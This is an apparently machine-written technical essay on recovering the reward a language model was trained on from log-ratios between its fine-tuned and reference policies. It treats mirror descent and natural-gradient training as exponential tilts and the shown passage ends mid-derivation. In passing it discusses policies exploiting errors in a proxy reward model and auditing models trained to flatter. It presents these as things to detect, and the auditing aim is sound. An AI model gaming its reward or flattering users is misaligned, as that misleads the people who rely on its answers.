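# Reading a reward from a policy stopped early: natural-gradient and mirror-descent iterates as exponential tilts of the reference

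## What does it mean to read a reward from a policy?

When developers fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, a scoring rule rates the model's answers to prompts, and training raises the probability of the answers that score well. Reading a reward from a policy means comparing an answer's probability before and after training and inferring from the change how the scoring rule rated that answer against others. A standard formula makes this inference exact for a model at the optimum of one common training objective. Most training runs stop short of that optimum, and many use a different objective. Two idealised training methods, mirror descent and the natural policy gradient, satisfy the same formula at every stage with only the scale changed, so the inference may also work for a model from an unfinished run.

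### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning treats a language model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over the responses it could give. In *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a policy π produces a whole response y to a prompt x with probability π(y|x), and a *reward* function assigns the pair a number r(x,y). The reward can come from a second neural network that imitates human judgements, or from a program, such as one that checks the final answer to a maths problem. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but for now we treat a whole response as a single choice.

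The *reference policy* π_0 is the model that training starts from. The *log-ratio* of a response is log π(y|x) − log π_0(y|x), the change in its log-probability through training. The log-ratio is log 2, or about 0.69, for a response whose probability rises from 1% to 2%, and about −0.69 for one whose probability halves.

Averaging the log-ratio over responses drawn from the trained policy gives the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy has moved:

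KL(π‖π_0) = Σ_y π(y|x) [log π(y|x) − log π_0(y|x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference splits evenly between two answers and the trained policy splits 90 to 10, the KL divergence is about 0.37.

Developers who train against a learned reward usually subtract a *KL penalty* of strength β, so that training maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_0)

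with responses y drawn from π. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Without it, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, training may exploit the reward model's errors.

### The optimum and its inversion

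Fix one prompt x, and suppose that π_0 gives every response some probability and that the reward has an upper bound. Define

π*(y|x) = π_0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

This is an *exponential tilt* of the reference. It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then divides by the *partition function* Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one.

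To see that no policy does better, take logarithms of the definition and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β [log π*(y|x) − log π_0(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Put the right-hand side in place of r in the training objective. The terms in π_0 cancel, and the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So π* is the unique maximiser, called the *KL-regularised optimum*. Control theorists knew the exponential form by the mid-2000s, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, remarks that the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it.

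*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the optimum differently, by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one. The resulting condition is equivalent to r(x,y) minus β times the log-ratio being the same for every response. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another would therefore change the expected reward and the penalty by the same amount. Tang and colleagues call this property generation consistency, and train models by reducing the variance of r(x,y) minus β times the log-ratio across responses.

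The line that expresses r through π* is the whole basis for reading a reward. A small example, with β = 1 and three possible responses, shows what it delivers:

| Response | π_0 | Reward r | π_0 × exp(r) | π* | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.793, whose logarithm is 1.027. Each log-ratio is the reward minus 1.027, so neighbouring log-ratios differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do.

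An investigator who has only the two policies does not know the 1.027. Computing Z(x) requires a sum over every possible response, and it also requires the reward, which the investigator is trying to find. More computation would not solve this, because different rewards can produce the same policy. Adding any amount f(x) to the rewards of all responses to one prompt multiplies both the numerator and the partition function by exp(f(x)/β), which cancels. Rewards of 5, 6 and 7 in the table would have produced the same π*. Rafailov and colleagues prove this in general. They also prove that each family of rewards differing only by such a constant for each prompt contains exactly one member that equals β times the log-ratio, the one for which Z(x) = 1. The zero point of a log-ratio is therefore an effect of normalisation, and it can mislead. Response B's reward of 1 is above the reference's average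 of 0.7, yet training lowered its probability slightly.

What remains is the difference between two responses to the same prompt, from which the constant drops out:

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β × (log-ratio of y₁ − log-ratio of y₂)

Log-ratios don't show how rewards compare across prompts, because they omit a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. If an answer to a cooking question has a log-ratio of 2 and an answer to a tax question has a log-ratio of 1, either could have earned the higher reward. The scale of the rewards is also undetermined unless the investigator knows β, since rewards of 0, 10 and 20 with β = 10 give the same policy as the table. The missing constant doesn't matter for direct preference optimisation, the training method that Rafailov and colleagues built on this inversion, because their model of human preferences depends only on the reward difference between two answers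 to the same prompt.

### Why anyone would want the reading

An auditor could read a reward from a fine-tuned model's policy to check what the model was trained to prefer. Developers may not publish their reward, and a published reward may favour things they did not intend, such as length or flattery. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) describes the objectives that language models implicitly optimise as "dangerously opaque", and infers a distribution over possible rewards from a model's behaviour, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. The log-ratio is more direct if the probabilities from both the fine-tuned model and the reference are available. The auditor could write two replies to one prompt, one that flatters the user and one that corrects them, and compare their log-ratios to see which reply training favoured and by how much.

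Researchers already use the log-ratio for other purposes. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) call it a "behavior delta". They take the log-ratio between a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and its base model, and add it to the log-probabilities of the 70-billion-parameter base. Across three model families, this kind of combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large fine-tuned models. This suggests that the log-ratio captures much of the effect of fine-tuning.

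The log-ratio between a fine-tuned model and its reference may not be a reward that anyone used in training. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, *any* fine-tuned model is the KL-regularised optimum for some reward, because one can take the log-ratio and call it the reward. Some of the models in their experiments, the Vicuna family, were trained to imitate people's conversations with ChatGPT, without any reward. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) applies the formula to two models from different companies, to find the reward that would turn Google's Gemma into Meta's Llama. This is a legitimate way to describe how the two models differ, though the raw log-ratio caused problems on very improbable tokens and needed reweighting. It does not describe how either model was made, since nobody trained one into the other. The narrower claim worth testing is that the log-ratio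 matches the reward developers actually used, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt.

There is some discouraging evidence on that claim. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers ranking a model's solutions to a maths problem by log-ratio and rejects the idea. The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its size tends to grow with length, and wrong solutions tend to be longer than right ones. When the reward only checks the final answer, the inversion formula implies that two correct solutions to the same problem have the same log-ratio at the exact optimum, however long they are. If the log-ratios of correct solutions vary with length under such a reward, the policy is not at the optimum.

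### How far real training is from the optimum

Nobody computes π* for a large language model. Training repeatedly samples responses, scores them and updates the policy, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. It often stops for reasons unrelated to convergence. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes runs with a KL penalty of strength 0.001 that end after a fixed number of steps. In *PRISM* (2026), the maths and coding scores of several models were still improving after hundreds of steps. Stopping early can also be deliberate, since gains on the reward model used for training may stop carrying over to a separate test model, as they did after about 150,000 training samples in an experiment recounted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

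Even a policy close to the optimum can give wrong rewards for rare responses. The rewritten objective shows that a policy falls short of the best possible value by β KL(π‖π*), and this divergence is an average over responses sampled from π, so rare responses barely affect it. Suppose a response has probability one in ten thousand under π* and one in a million under π. The error adds less than 0.0001 to the KL divergence, but the reward read from that response is wrong by β log 100, or 4.6β. This matters to an auditor looking for rare but serious behaviour, because the guarantee is weakest for rare responses.

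Many recent runs use no KL penalty. Developers worry less about errors in the reward when a program checks the answers, and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets β to 0 for that reason in runs of 140 steps. *DAPO* (2025) drops the penalty because training on long chains of reasoning moves the model far from its starting point anyway. The model does not always move far, though. The *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) reports that the measured KL divergence from the reference stayed below 0.3 over 150 steps without a penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that a penalty still helped stability and diversity when training began from a model that could already reason, but the developers reset the reference policy during training, so the penalty no longer tied the policy to the model it started from.

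When β is 0, the proof no longer applies. The formula also stops giving a reward, because it multiplies the log-ratio by β, and the log-ratios of an optimal policy need not reflect the reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with five responses, to which the reference assigns probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three are correct and earn a reward of 1; the others earn 0. One optimal policy keeps the correct answers in their old proportions, at 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Each then has a log-ratio of log 2, which correctly reflects their equal rewards. Another optimal policy puts all its probability on the first answer. Its log-ratio is log 10 for that answer and minus infinity for the other two correct ones, the same as for the wrong ones. Both policies have an expected reward of 1, so if training without a penalty leaves a policy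 from which the reward can be read, the explanation has to come from the path that training took.

### Terms for following training step by step

The *advantage* of a response is its reward minus the policy's average reward on the same prompt. If a policy gives equal probability to three answers with rewards 1, 0 and 0, the average is 1/3 and the advantages are 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3.

A *softmax* turns a list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so 0, 0 and log 2 become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. A *tabular policy* is a softmax policy with a separate adjustable number, or parameter, for every response to every prompt. Changing a parameter for a cooking question therefore doesn't affect the policy's answers to tax questions.

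The *step size* η scales each update. In ordinary gradient ascent, a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.1 raise a parameter by 0.2. The *total step* c is the sum of the step sizes so far, so ten steps of 0.1 give c = 1.

*Fisher information* measures how strongly a distribution responds to a small change in its parameters. For several parameters it is a matrix F, the average of the outer product of the gradient of log π with itself. A small parameter change δ moves the policy by a KL divergence of about ½ δᵀFδ. For a coin whose probability of heads is p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), the Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a fair coin and about 0.01 for one that lands heads 99% of the time. The same small change in θ therefore moves the fair coin about 25 times as far in KL divergence. The natural policy gradient multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of F to correct for such differences.

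Practical training differs from an exact update of a tabular policy in three ways that directly affect the log-ratio. Language models share parameters across responses and prompts. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, clips its updates. Training also uses estimated advantages, often from a learned network called a *critic*, and errors in these estimates enter the policy along with the reward.

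## Why does exact training tilt the reference by the reward at every step?

Suppose the policy is tabular, its updates are not clipped, and every update uses the true reward of every response. Each training step then multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of the step size times its reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Together, these steps amount to a single exponential tilt of the reference, with a scale c equal to the sum of the step sizes. The log-ratio of the policy to the reference therefore gives the reward, up to that scale and a constant for each prompt, whether training stops after a few steps or after thousands.

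A whole response still counts as one action, so the model draws a complete response to a prompt and then receives one reward for it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same simplification. A tabular policy shares no parameters between prompts, so the formulas below are for a single prompt and leave out x.

### One step of mirror descent

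*Mirror descent* trades expected reward against distance from the current policy. If training has reached the policy π_t, the next policy π_{t+1} is the one that maximises

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t)

When the step size η is small, the penalty for moving away from the current policy is large, so the policy changes little. The expression has the same form as the KL-regularised objective, with the current policy in place of the reference and 1/η in place of β.

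A Lagrange multiplier λ can enforce the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − (1/η) [log π(y) − log π_t(y) + 1] − λ = 0

and solving for the change in log-probability gives

log π(y) − log π_t(y) = η r(y) − (1 + ηλ)

The last bracket is the same number for every response. The constraint fixes it, so the new policy is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η r(y)) / Z_t, where Z_t = Σ_y π_t(y) exp(η r(y))

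The objective is strictly concave, which makes this solution the only maximum. The exponential also keeps every probability positive without a separate constraint.

Now write the update in logarithms for each step from 0 to T − 1 and add the equations together. Every intermediate policy appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

log π_T(y) − log π_0(y) = c r(y) − (log Z_0 + log Z_1 + … + log Z_{T−1})

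Here c is ηT, or the sum of the step sizes if they vary. The bracket again doesn't depend on the response, so

π_T(y) = π_0(y) exp(c r(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_0(y) exp(c r(y))

For two responses to the same prompt, the difference between their log-ratios is c times the difference between their rewards.

The cancellation works because expected reward is linear in the probabilities. Its derivative with respect to π(y) is r(y) however far the policy has moved, so each step adds another multiple of the same reward. An objective that is nonlinear in the policy would add something different at each step. A KL penalty toward the reference makes the objective nonlinear, but it is easy to handle.

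### The same step from the natural policy gradient

*A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2001) introduced the natural policy gradient as the direction of steepest improvement that accounts for the structure of the parameter space. On a tabular policy, its update is identical to that of mirror descent, even though it adjusts parameters while mirror descent solves for a new policy.

Write θ_y for the parameter of response y, so that π(y) = exp(θ_y) / Σ_z exp(θ_z). A small increase in θ_z raises log π(z) at the rate 1 − π(z) and lowers the log-probability of every other response at the rate π(z). Write J for the expected reward. Its ordinary gradient is

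∂J/∂θ_z = Σ_y π(y) r(y) (1[y = z] − π(z)) = π(z) (r(z) − J) = π(z) A(z)

where 1[y = z] equals 1 if the two responses are the same and 0 otherwise, and A(z) is the advantage. The factor π(z) is what prevents ordinary gradient ascent from producing a clean tilt, because it gives rare responses a much weaker push than common ones with the same advantage.

The Fisher information matrix F contains the same factor. For a tabular policy it is

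F = diag(π) − π πᵀ

so the diagonal entries are π(y)(1 − π(y)) and the others are −π(y)π(z). Multiply this matrix by the vector of advantages. The entry for response y is

(F A)(y) = π(y) A(y) − π(y) Σ_z π(z) A(z) = π(y) A(y)

The second term is zero because advantages average to zero under the policy. Multiplying the advantages by F therefore gives the ordinary gradient, and undoing the multiplication turns the gradient back into the advantages, which removes the factor π(y).

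F has no true inverse. Adding the same number to all the parameters leaves a softmax policy unchanged, so F sends any constant vector to zero. A pseudo-inverse picks one solution among many, all of which equal the advantages plus some constant. The constant has no effect on the policy, and the update becomes

θ_y ← θ_y + η A(y), so π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η A_t(y))

The advantage subtracts the average reward, which is the same for every response, so the average cancels in the normalisation and leaves the mirror-descent update, π_{t+1} ∝ π_t exp(ηr).

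*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves this form of the update for problems with many states and credits the observation to Kakade. The proof treats the natural gradient as a regression for weights w such that the inner product of w with the gradient of log π(y) predicts the advantage of y. Setting w equal to the advantages predicts them exactly. The same paper identifies the update with multiplicative weights, a classical online learning rule that multiplies each option's weight by an exponential of its payoff at each step. Barua and Khodadadian (2026), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient*, use the equivalence with mirror descent to carry convergence guarantees from one method to the other.

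With many prompts, the ordinary gradient for each prompt contains a factor for how often that prompt appears in training. The Fisher matrix contains the same factor, and the two cancel. Exact natural-gradient training therefore gives every prompt the same c, even if one appears a hundred times as often as another. Each prompt still has its own unknown constant, but a gap of 0.5 between the log-ratios of two responses to the same prompt corresponds to the same reward gap for every prompt.

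The other property is that multiplying by positive factors a finite number of times never turns a positive probability into zero, or a zero into a positive one. As Barua and Khodadadian note, every finite step preserves the set of responses the policy can give. The log-ratio is then finite for every response in that set, however bad its reward. An infinitely large step would put all the probability on the best responses and destroy the information about the rest.

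The published formula also divides the step size by 1 − γ, where γ is a discount that shrinks later rewards. A one-action problem has no later rewards, so the division is unnecessary here. Language models are usually trained without a discount, even when each token counts as an action. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) gives convergence guarantees for the natural policy gradient in that setting.

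### A worked example

Suppose the reference gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.01, 0.70 and 0.29, and their rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0. A is the best response but is rare, while B is nearly as good and much more common. Two steps of size 1 give a total step of 2.

| Response | Reward r | π_0 | π after c = 1 | π after c = 2 | Log-ratio at c = 1 | Log-ratio at c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
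| A | 1 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.288 | 0.474 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.700 | 0.844 | 0.921 | 0.188 | 0.274 |
| C | 0 | 0.290 | 0.142 | 0.063 | −0.712 | −1.526 |

Multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(2), exp(1.8) and 1 gives 0.0739, 4.2348 and 0.29, which sum to 4.5986. Subtracting the logarithm of that sum, 1.526, from 2, 1.8 and 0 gives the three log-ratios in the last column.

In the column for c = 2, the log-ratios of A and B differ by 0.2, and those of B and C by 1.8. Dividing these differences by c gives the reward gaps, 0.1 and 0.9. In the column for c = 1, the differences already equal the reward gaps.

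This policy is far from the optimum of an objective without a penalty, which would give A every time. After two steps the policy gives A only 1.6% of the time and B 92% of the time. The log-ratio already ranks A first after one step, though someone who looked only at the model's outputs would conclude that the reward favoured B. A becomes more likely than B only after a total step of about 42.5, because B starts out 70 times as likely and A's reward is only 0.1 higher.

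At the first step, the average reward under the reference is 0.64, so the advantages are 0.36, 0.26 and −0.64. The ordinary gradient multiplies these by the probabilities to give 0.0036, 0.182 and −0.186, which would move B's parameter about 50 times as far as A's. The natural gradient uses the Fisher matrix to undo this weighting, so it moves A's parameter further than B's, in line with their rewards.

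A single log-ratio followed over time can mislead. As training continues, B's log-ratio rises until c is about 5.6 and then falls. B's reward is still 0.9, but the policy's average reward is now higher. The gap between the log-ratios of B and C keeps growing by 0.9 for every unit of c, so an investigator should work with differences.

An investigator can read the reward exactly from an early policy only if they know the log-probabilities exactly. An error of 0.01 in the difference between two log-ratios becomes an error of 0.005 in the reward gap when c is 2, but an error of 1 when c is 0.01. Very early policies are therefore hard to read in practice, even when training follows the exact update.

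### Stopping early is the same as a stronger penalty

In this idealised setting, the tilted policy after a total step of c is also the KL-regularised optimum for a penalty of strength 1/c. The policy in the example took two steps with no penalty toward the reference, and a developer would get the same policy by setting β to 0.5 and training to convergence. The inversion formula therefore applies to a run stopped early, with β replaced by 1/c.

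The result has a continuous-time version that mathematicians knew from the theory of linear programming. Let the step size shrink while the number of steps grows, so that the total step becomes a continuous time t. The update turns into

d/dt log π_t(y) = r(y) − E[r]

where the average is over responses from π_t. This is the *Fisher–Rao gradient flow* of the expected reward, which means steepest ascent when Σ_y v(y)²/π(y) measures the squared length of a small change v in the probabilities. Under this measure, moving one percentage point of probability onto a rare response counts as a longer move than adding it to a common one.

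Müller, Çayci and Montúfar (2024), in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients*, give a short proof that the flow at time t uniquely maximises expected reward minus (1/t) KL(π‖π_0). They call this the *central path property*. For a single prompt, the proof goes as follows.

Let v be any small reallocation of probability between responses, so that its entries sum to zero. At the maximiser of the penalised problem, which we can call π̂, no reallocation changes the objective to first order. This condition is

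Σ_y v(y) [log π̂(y) − log π_0(y)] = t Σ_y v(y) r(y)

Along the flow, Σ_y v(y) log π_s(y) changes at the constant rate Σ_y v(y) r(y), since the average reward cancels when the entries of v sum to zero. Between time 0 and time t, it therefore changes by t Σ_y v(y) r(y), so π_t satisfies the same condition as π̂. Only one policy satisfies this condition for every v, so π_t = π̂.

*Hessian Riemannian gradient flows in convex programming* (2018) has a more general version, in which other measures of distance can replace the KL divergence. It also shows that for a linear objective, mirror-descent steps of any finite size land exactly on the continuous path, at a time equal to the sum of the step sizes. So one step of size 2 gives the same policy as two hundred steps of size 0.01.

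The general version also shows that the logarithm in the log-ratio comes from the KL divergence. Suppose each step instead penalised movement with the distance built from the log barrier, −Σ_y log π(y). By the same argument, 1/π_0(y) − 1/π_t(y) would then equal t r(y) plus a constant, and log-ratios would give distorted rewards. Reading a reward from log-ratios therefore assumes that training moved the policy approximately as KL-penalised steps would.

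The path also determines which optimal policy exact training approaches in the earlier example with three correct answers and no penalty. *Hessian Riemannian gradient flows in convex programming* proves that the flow converges to the optimal policy closest to its starting point. When KL divergence measures closeness, this policy keeps the correct answers in their original proportions rather than always giving the same one. At every finite time t, the three correct answers have equal log-ratios, each larger than the log-ratio of a wrong answer by t.

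We can read the reward from the policy long before training is guaranteed to have produced a good one. Müller and colleagues show that the expected reward at time t falls short of the best possible by at most the KL divergence of an optimal policy from the reference, divided by t. In the three-response example, that divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. At t = 2 the bound is 2.3, which is useless because the rewards all lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway. The actual shortfall is about 0.16.

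### Runs that already have a KL penalty

Many developers add a penalty of strength β to the training objective to keep the policy close to the reference, then stop before convergence. During training, the reward pushes each response's log-ratio away from zero while the penalty pulls it back.

Write ℓ_t(y) for the log-ratio after t steps. The derivative of the penalised objective with respect to π(y) is r(y) − β ℓ_t(y), apart from a constant. Huang and colleagues write the gradient of a penalised objective in this form, as if the reward of a response fell whenever its probability rose above the reference. An *explicit* update evaluates this adjusted reward at the current policy and takes an ordinary mirror-descent step with it:

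ℓ_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) ℓ_t(y) + η r(y) + constant

The log-ratio starts at zero. After one step it is η r(y), after two it is η r(y)[1 + (1 − ηβ)], and the terms continue as a geometric series. After T steps,

ℓ_T(y) = r(y) × [1 − (1 − ηβ)^T] / β + constant

The policy is again an exponential tilt of the reference by the reward, but the scale is now [1 − (1 − ηβ)^T]/β instead of ηT. As T grows, the scale approaches 1/β, its value at the KL-regularised optimum. If the step size varies, the product of the factors (1 − η_t β) replaces (1 − ηβ)^T.

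A *proximal* update instead looks for the next policy that maximises the whole penalised objective minus (1/η) KL(π‖π_t). It evaluates the penalty at the new policy, so the new log-ratio appears on both sides of the condition for a maximum. Solving for it gives

ℓ_{t+1}(y) = [ℓ_t(y) + η r(y)] / (1 + ηβ) + constant

and after T steps

ℓ_T(y) = r(y) × [1 − (1 + ηβ)^(−T)] / β + constant

With ηβ = 0.1, the two updates reach the following shares of the full tilt:

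| Steps | Explicit update | Proximal update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 99.1% |

A run that stops at 65% of the full tilt produces the policy that is optimal for a penalty about 1.5 times as strong as the one in its objective. Multiplying its log-ratios by β gives every reward gap at 65% of its true size, but the order of the responses and the ratios between the gaps are correct.

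The mistake is much larger when the penalty is weak. If β = 0.001, as in one of the setups mentioned earlier, and the step sizes sum to 10, the scale of the tilt is about 9.95, almost the same as without a penalty. The KL-regularised optimum would have a scale of 1,000. An investigator who multiplied the log-ratios by β would therefore underestimate every reward gap by a factor of about 100. For short runs with weak penalties, the total step is a much better guide to the scale than β.

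The explicit update needs a small enough step. With ηβ = 1 it reaches the optimum in one step, and between 1 and 2 it overshoots and oscillates toward the optimum. Above 2 the oscillations grow, and after an even number of steps the scale is negative, which reverses the ranking of the responses. The proximal update approaches the optimum from one side for any positive step size. In *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, Liu, Li and Wei (2024) prove a tight rate of 1/(1 + ητ)² per step near the optimum for natural policy gradient with an entropy bonus of strength τ, which acts like a KL penalty toward the uniform policy. Their rate matches the proximal update's factor of 1/(1 + ηβ) in the log-ratio, because the shortfall in the objective near the optimum is proportional to the square of the log-ratio error.

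Some developers replace the reference with the latest policy from time to time. Huang and colleagues analyse this practice as an approximate form of mirror descent, in which each stage solves a KL-regularised problem and the next stage starts from its solution. If every stage converges, each one adds 1/β to the scale of the tilt relative to the original model. Five stages with β = 1 therefore tilt the original model by five times the reward, although each stage tilts its own reference by only one times the reward. An investigator can recover the same reward gaps by dividing the final policy's log-ratios against the original model by 5, or its log-ratios against the last stage's reference by 1.

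### Evidence that early stopping acts like a penalty

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) noticed a resemblance between early stopping and KL penalties in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they trained models against a learned "proxy" reward. A larger "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, stood in for human judgement and labelled the proxies' training data. In one set of experiments, they ran PPO with several strengths of KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, whatever the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, an effect they described as "akin to early stopping".

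This was not obvious at the time. One reader of Leo Gao's LessWrong post about the work, also titled *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, commented that they had expected the penalty and early stopping to affect overfitting differently.

Exact training would produce the pattern in the gold scores. If every run moves along the path of tilts by the proxy reward, a stronger penalty only changes how far along the path it gets. The KL divergence from the reference increases along the path at a rate of c times the variance of the reward under the current policy. Two runs at the same KL divergence would therefore have the same policy and the same gold score.

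Under exact training, a run with a KL penalty and a run stopped early would also have the same proxy score at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues instead found that runs with a penalty reached higher proxy scores, so the penalty and early stopping were not equivalent in these runs, even though they had similar effects on the gold score. The exact tilt achieves the highest expected reward possible for a given KL divergence, so the lower proxy scores of the runs without a penalty suggest that at least those runs had left the path of exact training.

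The gold-score result is tentative. It comes from overlapping curves for one size of policy and one size of proxy, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also point out that PPO implicitly penalizes movement away from a recent version of the policy. Mirror descent has a similar penalty, which may partly explain the resemblance.

Another of their measurements is consistent with exact training but is only weak evidence for it. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Exact training also gives quadratic growth, with a KL divergence of about ½c² times the variance of the reward under the reference for a small total step c. But almost any smooth training process that moves away from the reference at a steady speed would show the same growth, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance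 over short ranges.

More recent theory gives a reason to expect the equivalence to fail for some common algorithms. Huang and colleagues study REINFORCE, which follows the ordinary gradient, on tabular policies with exact gradients. In their problem, the starting model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. Training then makes the probability of that response exponentially small before it recovers, even as the average reward rises, with or without a KL penalty toward the starting model. This cannot happen under the exact tilt, where the probability of the best response never falls because its reward is never below average. A REINFORCE run stopped during the decline would assign the best response a negative log-ratio, and no penalty strength would make that policy optimal. The theorem concerns a specially constructed problem and does not establish how often trained language models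 behave this way.

### The unknown scale and changing rewards

Even after exact training, the final policy does not determine c, just as a policy at the optimum does not determine β. A weak reward applied for a long time can produce the same policy as a strong reward applied briefly. We can calculate c if we know the step sizes, the number of steps and the strength of any penalty. Without that information, we can still recover the order of the rewards and the ratios of the gaps between them. In the three-response example, the gap between A and B is one ninth of the gap between B and C, whatever the value of c.

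One known reward gap is enough to determine the scale c. If a program gave 1 to correct answers and 0 to incorrect ones, the difference in log-ratio between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt is c. Since exact training gives all prompts the same c, the investigator could measure it on a maths problem and use it for any other prompt trained on in the same run with the same reward function.

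A further ambiguity arises if developers changed the reward during training, for example by adding a penalty for long answers or by retraining the reward model. Write r_t for the reward at step t. Without a KL penalty, the telescoping sum becomes

log π_T(y) − log π_0(y) = η_0 r_0(y) + η_1 r_1(y) + … + η_{T−1} r_{T−1}(y) + constant

The log-ratio gives the sum of all the rewards used in training, weighted by step size, regardless of their order. If a model trains for ten steps of 0.1 on a helpfulness reward and then for five steps of 0.1 on a safety reward, its log-ratio is the helpfulness reward plus half the safety reward. A response that scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on safety therefore has the same log-ratio as one that scores 0 and 2. We can't separate the two rewards using only the final policy and the reference, but we could with a copy of the model saved when the reward changed. That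 copy's log-ratio to the reference gives the helpfulness reward, and the final policy's log-ratio to the copy gives half the safety reward.

With a KL penalty, the order of the rewards does matter. Each explicit step multiplies the existing log-ratio by 1 − ηβ before adding the new reward, so the influence of old rewards fades. If ηβ is 0.1, a reward added ten steps before the last one counts about 35% as much as the last one. The log-ratio then mostly reflects what developers rewarded near the end of the run, and a preference they trained in early and later stopped rewarding may hardly show up.

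## Does this still hold when the policy writes one token at a time?

The result still holds for whole responses if the steps are small. Natural-gradient training on tokens raises each token's probability according to the expected reward after that token under the current policy. That expected reward changes as the policy improves, so no single token's log-ratio is proportional to a fixed reward. But the token log-ratios in a complete response sum to c times the reward, apart from a constant for the prompt and an error that shrinks with the step size. This relation fails when something other than the model, such as a tool or a user, adds text at random.

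### Q-values replace the reward

In a problem with several decisions, a *state* is the situation in which the policy chooses, and an *action* is what it chooses. For a language model, the state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action a is the next token. A tabular policy now has a separate parameter for each pair of state and action.

The *value* V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onward under the policy. The *Q-value* Q(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The *advantage* A(s,a) is Q(s,a) − V(s).

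All three depend on the policy, so write Q_k, V_k and A_k for their values after k training steps. The exact natural-gradient update multiplies π_k(a|s) by exp(η Q_k(s,a)) and renormalises in each state. After T steps, as Lee and Ryu write it for the undiscounted case,

π_T(a|s) ∝ π_0(a|s) exp(η [Q_0(s,a) + Q_1(s,a) + … + Q_{T−1}(s,a)])

Every Q-value in this sum was the reward itself when the policy made a single decision, but with several decisions each is computed under a different policy. Barua and Khodadadian point out that each iteration evaluates all positions under the current policy and then updates them together. The update to an early token therefore depends on how well the current policy finishes responses, before it has improved its later tokens.

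Suppose a response has two tokens, and the first is A or B. After A, one choice of second token gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. After B, both choices give 0.6. The reference policy assigns probability 1/2 to each choice at both positions.

Under the reference, A has a Q-value of 0.5 and B has 0.6, so the first update moves probability away from A, although the best response starts with A. With a step size of 1, the same update raises the probability of the good second token after A from 50% to 73%, which raises A's Q-value to 0.73. The second update therefore moves probability towards A. After two steps the exponents are 1.23 for A and 1.2 for B, even though neither token receives a reward by itself.

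### Adding up the tokens of one response

In ordinary language-model training, writing a token appends it to the text with certainty, and the reward r(y) arrives only when the response is complete. The Q-value of a token is therefore the value of the state it leads to, or r(y) for the last token.

Let s_1 = x be the prompt and s_i the state just before token i. The advantages along a response of n tokens sum to

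[V_k(s_2) − V_k(x)] + [V_k(s_3) − V_k(s_2)] + … + [r(y) − V_k(s_n)] = r(y) − V_k(x)

The intermediate values cancel. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) derives the same identity for any deterministic environment. The identity holds for every response, including those the policy would almost never write.

Replacing the Q-values by advantages changes only the normalisation, so one update is

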